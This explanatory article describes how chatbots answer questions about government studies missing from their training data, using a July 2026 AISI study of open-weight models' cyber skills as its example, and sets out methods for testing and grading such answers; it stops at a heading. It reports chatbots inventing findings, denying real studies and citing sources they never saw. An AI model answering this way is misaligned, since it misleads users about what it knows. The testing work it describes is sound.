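# Factual accuracy of chatbot answers about recent government studies the model has not read

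## What it means for a chatbot not to have read a study

Many people now ask a chatbot what a report found instead of reading the report. The chatbot uses a language model trained on an enormous body of text. If a government study came out after the training, or wasn't included in the text, the model has nothing about it to recall. The chatbot sometimes says it has no information about the study, but it can also invent a finding, present an older study's result as the new one, or say that the study doesn't exist. An invented finding can look exactly like one recalled from the training text.

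The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The study is a good example because it is short, its main result fits on one line, and it appeared within weeks of one leading model's reliable knowledge cutoff.

### How a study gets into a model

During training, the developer's software feeds text to the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model predicts the next word a little better each time. The model keeps the adjusted numbers but not the documents. A finding repeated on hundreds of web pages affects those numbers strongly, while a figure that appeared once, in an annex, may have no lasting effect, so a model "reads" a document only in a loose sense. *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes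 the resulting knowledge as uneven, solid on well-covered topics and "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche". A new government study is recent and often niche.

Developers also leave out a good deal of text, so even a report that has been public for years can be missing from the training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released on 1 September 2026, the training data combine public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company's web crawler follows site operators' instructions to stay off their pages and does not enter pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. Anthropic then removes duplicates and filters what remains.

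A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff is gradual, and Anthropic gives two dates for it. A model's knowledge is most complete up to the reliable cutoff, but its training data run to a later date. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two dates were January and July 2025. This gap is probably because people keep writing about any given month long afterwards, so the last months before the data end have the least text about them.

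A model's release date is a poor guide to which studies it has read. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data. The model would therefore not have read a report published in March 2026.

The chatbot then wraps the model in further text. Ahead of the user's first message comes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the one for Claude's own website and apps. It states a reliable cutoff of the end of June 2026, and it has a slot into which the software writes the current date. Both matter, because a model has no clock. With the two dates in front of it, a model can work out that a study from July falls in the stretch it knows little about, even if nothing else about the study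 is familiar. (The title of the AISI study contains no date, so a user who leaves the date out of the question takes that clue away.)

A system prompt can also supply facts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is for a model whose reliable knowledge cutoff is the end of May 2026. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic writes that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", so the same model would have no information about them without it.

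Web search works in a similar way. The chatbot sends a query and receives the results as text, which the model can use for the rest of the conversation, though it learns nothing lasting from them. If search is off or unused and the user has supplied no document, the model answers from memory.

### Four ways of being unread

A study is unread when its findings appear neither in the model's training data nor in the conversation. The obvious cause is publication after the model's training cutoff, so whether a study is unread depends on the model as much as on the study. The technology magazine Stuff's *Here’s the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* gives 1 December 2025 as the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model is missing the whole first half of 2026, including many documents that Fable 5.1 may have read. A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. After Fable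 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Models overview* still listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four current models.

A study published before a model's training cutoff can also be missing from the training text, or appear there so rarely that the model learned nothing usable from it. Often this is true of parts of a study. A future model trained on text from autumn 2026 will probably learn AISI's headline figure, because newspapers and blogs repeated it. It may well never learn what AISI explains in a footnote, that the 70 test tasks are a subset of a suite of 96, chosen so that older models could be compared. For a question about that footnote, the model has not read the study.

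Sometimes a chatbot could find the study with a web search but doesn't run one. Users can switch web search off in Claude's settings, and an organisation's administrator can disable it for everyone. Stuff points out that even when search is on, it helps only if the chatbot uses it.

The last and most mundane way is that the user wrongly believes the chatbot has the document. The upload may have failed, or the user may have forgotten to attach the file or pasted a link that the chatbot did not open, leaving the model with only the address. This must happen fairly often, since Anthropic warns both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in their prompts that a message can imply a file is present when there is none. Anthropic's system card includes a measure of the failure that can follow, "input hallucination", which covers making up or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, search results and other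 tool outputs, or earlier messages. This can happen whatever the model's cutoff date, even with a report from 1998.

### The AISI study

AISI tests advanced AI models for the British government and has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. In a July study, it examined how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, because defenders can use that time to prepare. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

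AISI ran two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each task. It then looked for closed models with comparable scores and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

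AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. AISI's headline finding is therefore a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

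The headline that open models are 4 to 7 months behind simplifies the results a bit. Both the 4-month and the 7-month figures come from GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what the open models can do. It also says that the results don't support conclusions about anything other than cyber capabilities. An answer that gives only the headline leaves out these caveats.

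AISI tested a model from June and described a release planned for the end of July as upcoming, which places the study just after Fable 5.1's reliable cutoff at the end of June. Anthropic's system card also gives June 2026, without distinguishing the reliable cutoff from the training data cutoff. These dates make it likely that Fable 5.1 has not read the study, but they do not prove it, because training data can extend past a reliable cutoff. Testers can check a cutoff themselves.

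### Why a guess can come so close

Government studies are easy to guess at because the agencies are well known and the titles follow patterns. Many studies also belong to a series, so last year's edition provides a template with plausible numbers. AISI is starting such a series, and the trade body techUK called the institute's first general survey of the field "the first of many". The July study is even easier to guess at because its title implies that open models are behind and that the study measures how far. The answer must therefore be the size of a gap, and anybody who follows the field would expect it in months.

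News coverage is another source of secondhand information about a study. Most readers and most web pages get their information about a government report from articles, and announcements can appear before the report itself. In the July study, AISI said that it would test another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It later did so with its American counterpart, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Training data that ended between the two publications could include the plan to test Kimi K3 but not the results. Articles can also omit details or get them wrong. The Decoder gave the July study's full range in its text but only four months in the headline. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gave the correct range but used the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute.

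That coverage came after Fable 5.1's cutoff, but plenty of other relevant text came before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an estimate of 29 May 2026 by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that open models lag closed ones by four months. This is an average since January, measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability that was not meant to isolate hacking. An earlier edition of the estimate put the lag at three months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the survey that techUK was describing, put the general gap at four to eight months, using outside data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a page on a personal site, put GLM-5.2 itself 3.4 months behind on another general index in mid-June.

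A model that has learned some of this can write the following made-up example without having read the July study: "AISI found that leading open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 trail the closed frontier by roughly four to eight months on cyber tasks." One end of that range is off by a month, but many people would accept the sentence even with the study open in front of them.

The guess fails on follow-up questions about the trend or the cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, whereas AISI found that the cyber gap was narrowing. A guess based on Epoch AI's work would therefore get the number nearly right but the trend backwards, and the trend is a large part of why AISI thinks defenders have little time. The older material also lacks AISI's cost comparison, in which a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85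 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Truth and grounds

Anyone checking an answer like the constructed one needs to find out whether it is true, meaning that it matches what AISI reported. They also need to find out separately whether the model had grounds for it, meaning that the finding was in its training text or in the conversation.

The constructed answer is nearly true but has no grounds. Conversely, a chatbot that searched the web, saw only The Decoder's headline and reported a lag of four months would have some grounds but would leave out most of the range. Truth is easier to check than grounds because the study is public. Developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to infer from dates and circumstances whether a model could have had grounds.

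How a chatbot arrived at a number matters even when the number is right, because the person asking cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the study or from a guess. The process that produced "four to eight months" would also produce the backwards trend in the next sentence, in the same confident tone. It is least reliable for studies with surprising results, which are the ones people most need to hear about accurately.

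A chatbot that has not read a study may still have grounds for related claims. In another constructed example, it could reply that it has not seen the July study, but that Epoch AI put the general lag at about four months in May. It has grounds for both statements, and the reply is more helpful than a bare refusal. Anthropic asks for roughly this in its instructions to Fable 5.1, which say to give the latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be out of date, and suggest a web search. Where the model has "no real basis" for a specific figure, it should say that it does not know. Anthropic also tells it neither to confirm nor to deny claims from after June 2026 that it cannot check. This rules out the opposite mistake of assuring a user that a real study does not exist.

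## Choosing an unread study and writing the questions

A test of how a chatbot handles an unread study fails if the model has read it, because a correct answer is then ordinary recall. Choosing a study that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff reduces this risk but does not remove it, because developers' stated cutoffs can be months off and findings often get out before the report that contains them. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, needed events that a model knew nothing about for an experiment on judging false claims. They chose events from after the model's cutoff and still checked its memory of each one.

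### Three dates for one cutoff

A tester can look up a model's cutoff in the developer's documentation, ask the model for it, or measure it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared these three methods for 35 models. It measures a cutoff by asking a model about dated news events and finding the point at which the model stops answering correctly.

They began with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those that covered the same story on the same day. A language model drafted roughly 8,400 questions from the articles. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers were hard to predict before the event. One example is a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They prompt the model to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. An LLM judge, a language model that grades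 answers, scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 against the reference answer.

In order of event date, the scores usually form a plateau and then a cliff. The edge is blurry, though, since a model misses some events from before its cutoff and guesses a few from after it. To locate the edge, Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. PELT divides the sequence into stretches and puts a price on every possible division:

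total cost = misfit within the stretches + penalty × number of cuts

A common measure of misfit is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the average of its stretch. Take the made-up scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and a penalty of 2 per cut. With no cuts, the average is 0.875 and the misfit is 6.875. A cut after the fourth score reduces the misfit to 0.75, for a total of 2.75 with the penalty. Another cut after the second score reduces the misfit to 0.5 but adds a second penalty, which raises the total to 4.5. The lowest total therefore comes from a single cut, where the scores drop to 0. PELT doesn't need the number of cuts in advance, so it can find none, one or several in a model's scores.

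| Model | Stated by the developer | Given by the model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023 and January 2025 |

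Grok-4 is the simplest case. It averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 until late 2024 and then dropped off within weeks, close to the date that xAI states. The date the model itself gave was a year too early. (The paper has November 2023 in one place and October 2023 in another.)

GPT-OSS-120B's average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. The cutoff the model gave when asked was two years before that drop. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Its accuracy on weekly news quizzes dropped around March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December 2023.

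Claude Sonnet 4 has two breaks. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a thinner layer of newer text. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Models from nine developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral, have a break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same month. It seems more likely that the questions get harder from that point, or that less of the later news was available to train on.

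A bigger problem for a tester is that *LLMLagBench* estimates the earliest date at which a model's knowledge probably runs out, while choosing an unread study requires the latest date of any text the model could have been trained on. The monthly scores on the online leaderboard that Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues keep for *LLMLagBench* show how far apart the two dates can be. Claude Opus 4.5 has a measured break in January 2025 and a stated cutoff of August 2025. It scored 0.62 on events from February, 0.21 on March, 0.46 on April, and close to zero from June onwards. Its training data therefore probably included some news from April 2025, so a study from that month would be a poor choice even though it came out three months after the measured break.

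A developer's stated cutoff can also be too early. Grok-4 averaged a full point on events from December 2024, the month after its stated cutoff. The safest approach is to take the latest date that any of this evidence supports and add a few months. For an open-weight model, the cutoff cannot be later than the release date, because the downloaded file does not change afterwards. The release date is a less reliable limit for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

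The model's own answer adds almost nothing. In a consumer chatbot such as Claude, it may simply repeat the date in the system prompt.

By this standard, AISI's July study is a risky choice for Fable 5.1, since there is hardly any gap between the model's cutoff and the study's publication. LLMLagBench can't check this because its questions stop in October 2025, so a tester would have to write new ones about the spring and summer of 2026. Testing an older model as well is easier. GPT-5.5, which has a reported cutoff of 1 December 2025, predates the study and both of the Chinese models that AISI tested. Most people use newer models, so it makes sense to test both and treat the results for Fable 5.1 as less certain.

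### Findings that get out before the study

The training data can include a study's findings even if it doesn't include the study itself. Agencies circulate drafts for comment, brief journalists before publication and release interim figures, and officials mention results in speeches and hearings. A tester should search for the title, the main figures and the names of what the agency examined, and record the date of every earlier mention.

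For the AISI study, a question about GLM-5.2 is a bit safer than one about DeepSeek V4-Pro because GLM-5.2 is the newer model. It came out in June 2026, so results about it should not be older than that. This includes both ends of the headline range of 4 to 7 months, which are based on GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in the spring, so AISI could have had results for it by then, and someone could have mentioned them publicly.

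A tester can still use a study that was partly leaked before the model's cutoff. If a press release gave the headline figure, for example, the tester can drop the question about it and keep the ones about details. A draft with different numbers can even help show where an answer came from. Suppose a health ministry's draft put the average waiting time at 41 days and the final report put it at 38. If a chatbot answers 41, the draft's figure was probably in its training data.

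Models can change after the tester has checked them. A developer can release a newer version under the same name, or add facts to the system prompt, as Anthropic did when it told Opus 5 about two suspended models. The tester should record the exact version and the date, and finish the test within a few days. Glockner and colleagues point out that tests built on recent news lose their value once developers train newer models on that news. The same will happen to any test built on the AISI study, and sooner if the tester publishes the questions with their answers.

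### Asking the model what it remembers

The remaining check is to question the model directly. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, using a list of 20 events or topics from after that date. For each one, they asked the model when it happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, what specific facts it could recall and how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 5. They discarded the 12 for which the model reported reliable knowledge, with a confidence of 4, and kept the eight for which it recalled nothing and gave a confidence of 1. One of the eight, violent crime in the United States, is about as close to an unread government study as any topic in the experiment, because its true claims came mostly from the FBI's statistics for 2024.

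For the second stage, another model had written 800 false claims about the eight events. GPT-4o-mini had to judge each claim and choose one of four grounds for its verdict:

- recall of specific facts (1 claim)
- general knowledge of the topic (370 claims)
- a familiar pattern, such as a well-known conspiracy theory (31 claims)
- no reliable basis (398 claims)

For just over half of the claims, the model reported having some relevant information even though the event was new to it. The AISI study presents the same difficulty.

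Both stages depend on the model's own reports, which is a serious weakness because models report their own cutoffs badly. The second stage also may not reveal whether a model has information about an event. Guo and colleagues repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose January 2025 cutoff falls after the 2024 events they had chosen. It reported having no basis for judging 105 of the 240 claims in their main sample, compared with 108 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers explain that the claims were invented, so a model could have detailed information about the event and still have no basis for judging them. A tester who wants to know whether a model has read a study should therefore ask about the study's real findings.

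Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, used a stricter check when testing whether models can ignore what they know about events after a given date. To establish that a model knew about each event, they asked it for the event's exact date and kept only the events it dated correctly. The tester here wants the reverse, a study whose details the model can't produce. With search off, the tester can ask for AISI's estimate of what a full attempt at a cyber range cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and insist on a guess. If the model gives a figure very near $1.19, it has almost certainly read about the study.

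Insisting on a guess matters because some models refuse questions about anything after their stated cutoff, even things they have read about. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a study is unread. Several wrong guesses about details that nobody could infer without reading the study are better evidence, though not proof.

*ExAnte* also shows that a tester can't make up for using a study the model has read by telling the model to assume that today is a date before publication. Liu and colleagues gave GPT, Gemini and Claude models such instructions, and the models frequently used later knowledge anyway.

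### Four studies to ask about

The test needs other studies for comparison, because a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to every question would score perfectly on an unread study but be useless.

| Study | What the model has to go on | A good answer from memory | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread study | Nothing on the findings, perhaps a lot on the subject | That it has no information about the findings | Abstention, fabrication or denial |
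| Control study | The findings | The findings | Whether the model abstains only when it should |
| Previous edition | The older findings | The older findings, with their date | Whether a wrong answer is a substitution |
| Invented study | Only the title | That it has no record of such a study | What the model makes up from a title |

The control study should come from the same agency as the unread one and match it as closely as possible in subject and news coverage. One of AISI's early evaluations would do. The tester has to confirm that the model can answer questions about it, since Claude Sonnet 4's scores show that knowledge can be patchy for almost two years before the cutoff. This check should preferably use a different question from the test, because a model that has already answered a question correctly will nearly always answer it correctly again.

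The previous edition helps to explain wrong answers. If a chatbot gives a wrong figure for the new study and the same figure for last year's edition, it has probably substituted one for the other. This works only if the finding has changed between editions. The AISI study is the first of its series, and the closest substitute for a previous edition is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose general gap of four to eight months is very close to the new range. A tester would therefore have to look for other signs, such as an answer that describes a gap in general ability when the question was about hacking.

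The invented study shows how the model responds when there are no findings to know. The model has little way to distinguish it from a real study it hasn't read, because in both cases it has only a plausible title. A chatbot that says the invented study doesn't exist is right, but if it says the same about the real one, its first answer was correct only by luck. The comparison can also reveal leaks. If a model abstains on several invented titles but gives a specific answer about the supposedly unread study, the tester has reason to suspect that the model has read something about that study.

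### Whether it exists and what it found

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, the largest test with invented names, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms, events, conferences and other things and asked language models about them. They invented events by joining a common pattern from real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word from the same category, producing names such as "Battle for Wagner". They invented technical terms by replacing half of the words in real ones. They then discarded every name that occurred in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each answer, they used an LLM to judge whether the model had abstained. Any answer that treated the name as real without enough caveats counted as a hallucination, which in this case amounts to a fabrication.

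Some of the questions asked whether the thing existed. Others assumed it did and asked, for example, what it meant or when or where it happened. Across the full set, six widely used open models hallucinated in 16.2% of answers about existence and 33.4% of answers about meaning. The difference could be much larger for a single model. On a smaller set of invented technical terms, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 33% to 87%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 35%.

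Presupposing that something exists seems to make fabrication more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation. On invented events and other named things, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in about 29% of answers to both kinds of question. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14% of answers about whether a term existed but in only 1% when asked for its date of origin, even though that question presupposes the term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places leave less room for a plausible answer than open questions about meaning. Asking whether something exists is also a different task from asking what it means, because it needs only a yes or no.

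A cleaner comparison asks for the same information both times and changes only the presupposition. For the running example, the two versions could be:

- "What did the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* find?"
- "Did the UK AI Security Institute publish a study in July 2026 called *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If it did, what did it find?"

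People who have just heard about a study will almost always ask the first question, so it deserves more weight. The second prompts the model to check whether it has any record of the study. If the model has not read the study, neither yes nor no is a good answer to the second question, because the model has no basis for either.

The tester should then ask both questions about an invented title. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Marine Navigation?*, invented by the same method as "Battle for Wagner", would be suitable if a search of AISI's publications and the wider web finds no study with that title. A title about chemistry or biology would be riskier, since AISI might well publish such a study. Jung and Gonen acknowledge a similar problem with the names they invented. Their text collection ends in 2023, so some of the names could have come into use since then.

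They also asked eight models about real things, both common and rare, and counted how often the models abstained. Abstention rates for invented names correlated much more closely with those for rare real names (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with those for common ones (0.322). This supports using invented studies as stand-ins for unread ones, although a rare thing is not quite the same as an unread one. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones, a tendency that a control study is meant to detect.

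An abstention can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen closely read 64 abstentions and found that 23 included specific claims about related things. In 11 of the 64, some of these claims were false or made up. A tester should therefore keep the full text of every answer.

### Answers that a model could guess

A question is useless for this purpose if a model can answer it correctly without having read the study. Questions about official statistics are especially prone to this problem. In a constructed example, a monthly unemployment rate stays the same in half of all months, moves by 0.1 points in 40% and moves by 0.2 points in 10%, with rises and falls equally likely. A model that repeats last month's figure will be exactly right half the time and within 0.1 points 90% of the time. If its figure is two months old, it will still be exactly right about a third of the time and within 0.1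 points more than three-quarters of the time. Over 30 such questions, a model repeating two-month-old figures would get about ten exactly right without having read a single release, while a model that abstained would get none.

Treating near misses as evidence of memory can make this worse. When *ExAnte* asks for a share price a year ahead, it treats an answer within 3% of the true price as a sign that the model remembered it. This is reasonable for share prices, which few people can predict that closely. But 3% of a 4.3% unemployment rate is about 0.13 points, so nine times out of ten the same rule would flag a model that repeated last month's figure as having read the new one.

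Pęzik and colleagues rejected many of their candidate questions by hand, including one about US life expectancy in 2021 and how far it had fallen since 2020. A model could still guess the answers to some of the questions they kept. One asked who won a tennis semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, which a random guess would get right half the time. They found that one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, because of lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge.

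It is better to measure the success rate of guessing than to calculate it. In the news quizzes that Glockner and colleagues used, each question had four options, so blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did better than that even on news it had not seen, probably because it could rule out some options by common sense.

For a government study, the tester can get a baseline by repeating the previous edition's figure and by collecting guesses from a much older model and from people who follow the field but haven't read the study. The tester should drop any question for which too many of these guesses are correct, and set the cutoff before seeing the answers of the model under test.

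AISI's headline finding would probably fail this check, as the guess of "four to eight months" in the constructed answer showed. The tester should still ask about it, because users want to know it, but a correct answer should not count as a sign that the model had read the study. The direction of the trend alone is also easy to guess, since a gap can only narrow, widen or stay the same. The old and new ranges, 6 to 10 months and 4 to 7 months, are harder to guess together. The best questions are about details with no obvious answer, such as the cost of an attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro or the number of tasks AISI used (70 from a suite of 96).

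### Conditions to fix and report

The same model can give quite different answers under different conditions, so a result means little unless the tester reports those conditions. The most important is whether web search is on. With search on, the chatbot may find and read the study, so the test measures whether it looks for the study and reads it properly. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because nothing comes up. To test answers from memory, the tester should turn search off and check that the chatbot did not use it.

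The tester should also report whether the model was given the current date and whether the question gives the study's date. Consumer chatbots usually get the current date from the system prompt, but testers who use the developer's programming interface often send no system prompt. Without the current date, the model can't determine whether July 2026 is in the past or the future, and may be more likely to deny that the study exists.

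Telling the model it may say "I don't know" also affects its answers. LLMLagBench's prompt includes this permission explicitly, along with an instruction not to speculate, while PhantomBench's questions include neither. That difference alone means their figures shouldn't be compared directly. Ordinary users rarely give this permission, so the main version should be the plain question, with the permission tested as a separate condition.

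Finally, the tester has to ask each question more than once. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model that abstains the first time may fabricate an answer the next. If it fabricates in 20% of its answers to a question, someone who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Asking ten times in separate conversations lowers the chance of missing the problem to about 11%, and asking 20 times lowers it to about 1%. Many researchers set the randomness to zero so that others can reproduce their results, as Jung and Gonen did for Gemini, but this hides the variation that users see.

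Four studies with two wordings each make eight questions. Search, the date and the permission can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Asking every question ten times under each combination produces 640 answers per model. A tester who can't collect that many should cut conditions before studies, because even a thousand answers about the AISI study would show only how a model handles that one study.

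## Telling the kinds of answer apart and grading them

A test like this produces hundreds of answers, and the tester has to decide what kind each one is before scoring it. Sorting them only into right and wrong would put "I don't know what AISI found" in the same category as an invented finding. Neither answers the question, but only the invented finding misleads the user.

### Eight kinds of answer

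The table gives a constructed answer of each kind to the question of what AISI's July 2026 study found.

| Kind | Constructed answer | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and correct | "AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier." | The chatbot searched the web and opened the study |
| Correct by guess | "AISI found that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber." | Search was off and the model had not read the study |
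| Plain abstention | "I don't have any information about what that study found." | It gives no finding |
| Abstention with accurate background | "I don't know what that study found. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months. A web search should turn up the new figures." | The background is true and has its own source |
| Abstention followed by invented detail | "I can't confirm the exact figures, but AISI ran 120 tasks and concluded that the gap was widening." | AISI reported 70 tasks and a narrowing gap |
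| Substitution | "The study found that the gap has narrowed over two years and is now four to eight months." | This is the finding of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* |
| Fabrication | "AISI tested 12 open-weight models, and the best of them was 14 months behind." | Nothing the model had read supports it |
| Denial | "AISI has not published a study with that title." | AISI has published it |

A lucky guess can match a grounded answer word for word, but it is still a fabrication because the model had no basis for it. It needs its own row because counting it as grounded would overstate what the model knows, and counting it as wrong would overstate how often users receive false information.

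The tester can separate the two by logging the text the chatbot was given. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a study of AI systems whose search tool refuses to return results, lists correct answers separately if no passage shown to the model contained the answer. With search off, the model is shown no passages, so a correct answer about an unread study comes from a guess or a leak.

A chatbot's account of its sources is poor evidence of where its answer came from. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Search-R1 abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions, however often the search tool refused. In 72% of the resulting wrong answers, the system cited a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen, in one case after four refusals in a row. An answer should therefore get no credit for opening with "According to the report".

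Substitutions are easy to mistake for fabrications unless the tester has a list of similar findings to compare them with. For the AISI study, the list should include a remark by Andrew Strait, an official at the institute. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported on 4 June that Strait had said open models might be only five to seven months behind. Fable 5.1 may have learned this, since the report came out before its cutoff. If the model gives "five to seven months" as the result of the July study, the answer is probably a substitution, but the figure is accurate background if the model attributes it to an AISI official speaking in June.

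A matching number alone doesn't prove a substitution, because a model could also guess "four to eight months". A second matching detail makes the case much stronger. For example, the constructed substitution in the table also repeats the earlier AISI report's claim that the gap narrowed over two years.

Denials and abstentions can differ by only a few words. "I have no record of that study" is an abstention because it describes the model's knowledge, whereas "that study does not appear to exist" is a denial, even with the hedge, because it describes the world. A model without the current date may say that July 2026 has not happened yet. This is also a denial, because it leads the user to believe that the study cannot exist.

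### Borderline answers

Suppose a chatbot replies, in another constructed example, "I haven't seen the study, but it probably found a gap of about six months." Published tests would grade this hedged guess differently:

- *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, instructs its LLM judge that a hedged guess such as "Most likely red" is not an abstention.
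- *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of unanswerable questions, counts an expression of high uncertainty as an abstention.
- Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use a prompt adapted from AbstentionBench that also counts making assumptions.
- *Search Engines Never Say No* puts hedged answers in the same column as wrong ones.

A model that hedges a lot could look cautious in one test and unreliable in another, because tests have different rules for classifying hedged answers. Differences in abstention rates across tests are therefore partly due to these rules.

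A grader can tell hedged answers about unread studies apart by what the hedge applies to. "It probably found a gap of about six months" attributes a number to AISI and then softens it. A chatbot could instead say, "I don't know what AISI found, but I would have expected about six months, given that Epoch AI put the general gap at four months in May." This is a forecast labelled as one, and it isn't a fabrication because it reports no finding. A grader can check an answer by deleting the hedging words, as people who quote a chatbot often do, and seeing whether the rest of the sentence claims to report the study's result.

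The tester should put answers that the chatbot labels as forecasts in their own category and check the reasons given for them. If the chatbot cites an estimate that Epoch AI never published, the answer belongs with those in which the chatbot abstains and then invents details. Hedged guesses about the study's finding also need their own label, so that the tester can report results with and without them.

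Jung and Gonen had their judge sort abstentions about invented names into finer groups, some of which mean something different when the study is real. In one group, the chatbot suggests that the user has confused the name with another. "You may be thinking of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*" is fine if the chatbot leaves open that the July study exists, but it becomes a denial if the chatbot insists that the user is mistaken. In another group, the chatbot breaks the name into parts and guesses its meaning. For the AISI study, it would say something like "The title suggests that open models are behind", which is true and harmless as long as the chatbot says that it is reading the title.

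The most troublesome answers avoid the question but treat its subject as real. Jung and Gonen count such answers as abstentions, and their example is a reply that something "is not something that was released at a certain point". The equivalent answer about a government study would be "The study does not put a number on the gap", but this is a fabrication because it makes a false claim about the study's contents.

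A chatbot may abstain on only part of a question. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, added "partial abstention" to its rubric because its judge had failed to recognise cases where an agent refuses the problematic step but completes the safe ones. If a user asks who runs AISI and what its July study found, a chatbot working from memory should answer the first part and abstain on the second. The tester has to tell the judge to grade only the part about the finding.

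Vague answers also need a grading rule. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructed its human graders to mark an answer incorrect if it was not specific enough, for example "December" when the full answer was "December 20". They could accept extra details that were not wrong. By this standard, "several months behind" is incorrect, and so is the bare "four months" in the headline of The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. This strictness is appropriate here, though it might seem harsh in an ordinary quiz, because users learn little more from a vague answer than from the study's title.

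### Anthropic's rule for questions past the cutoff

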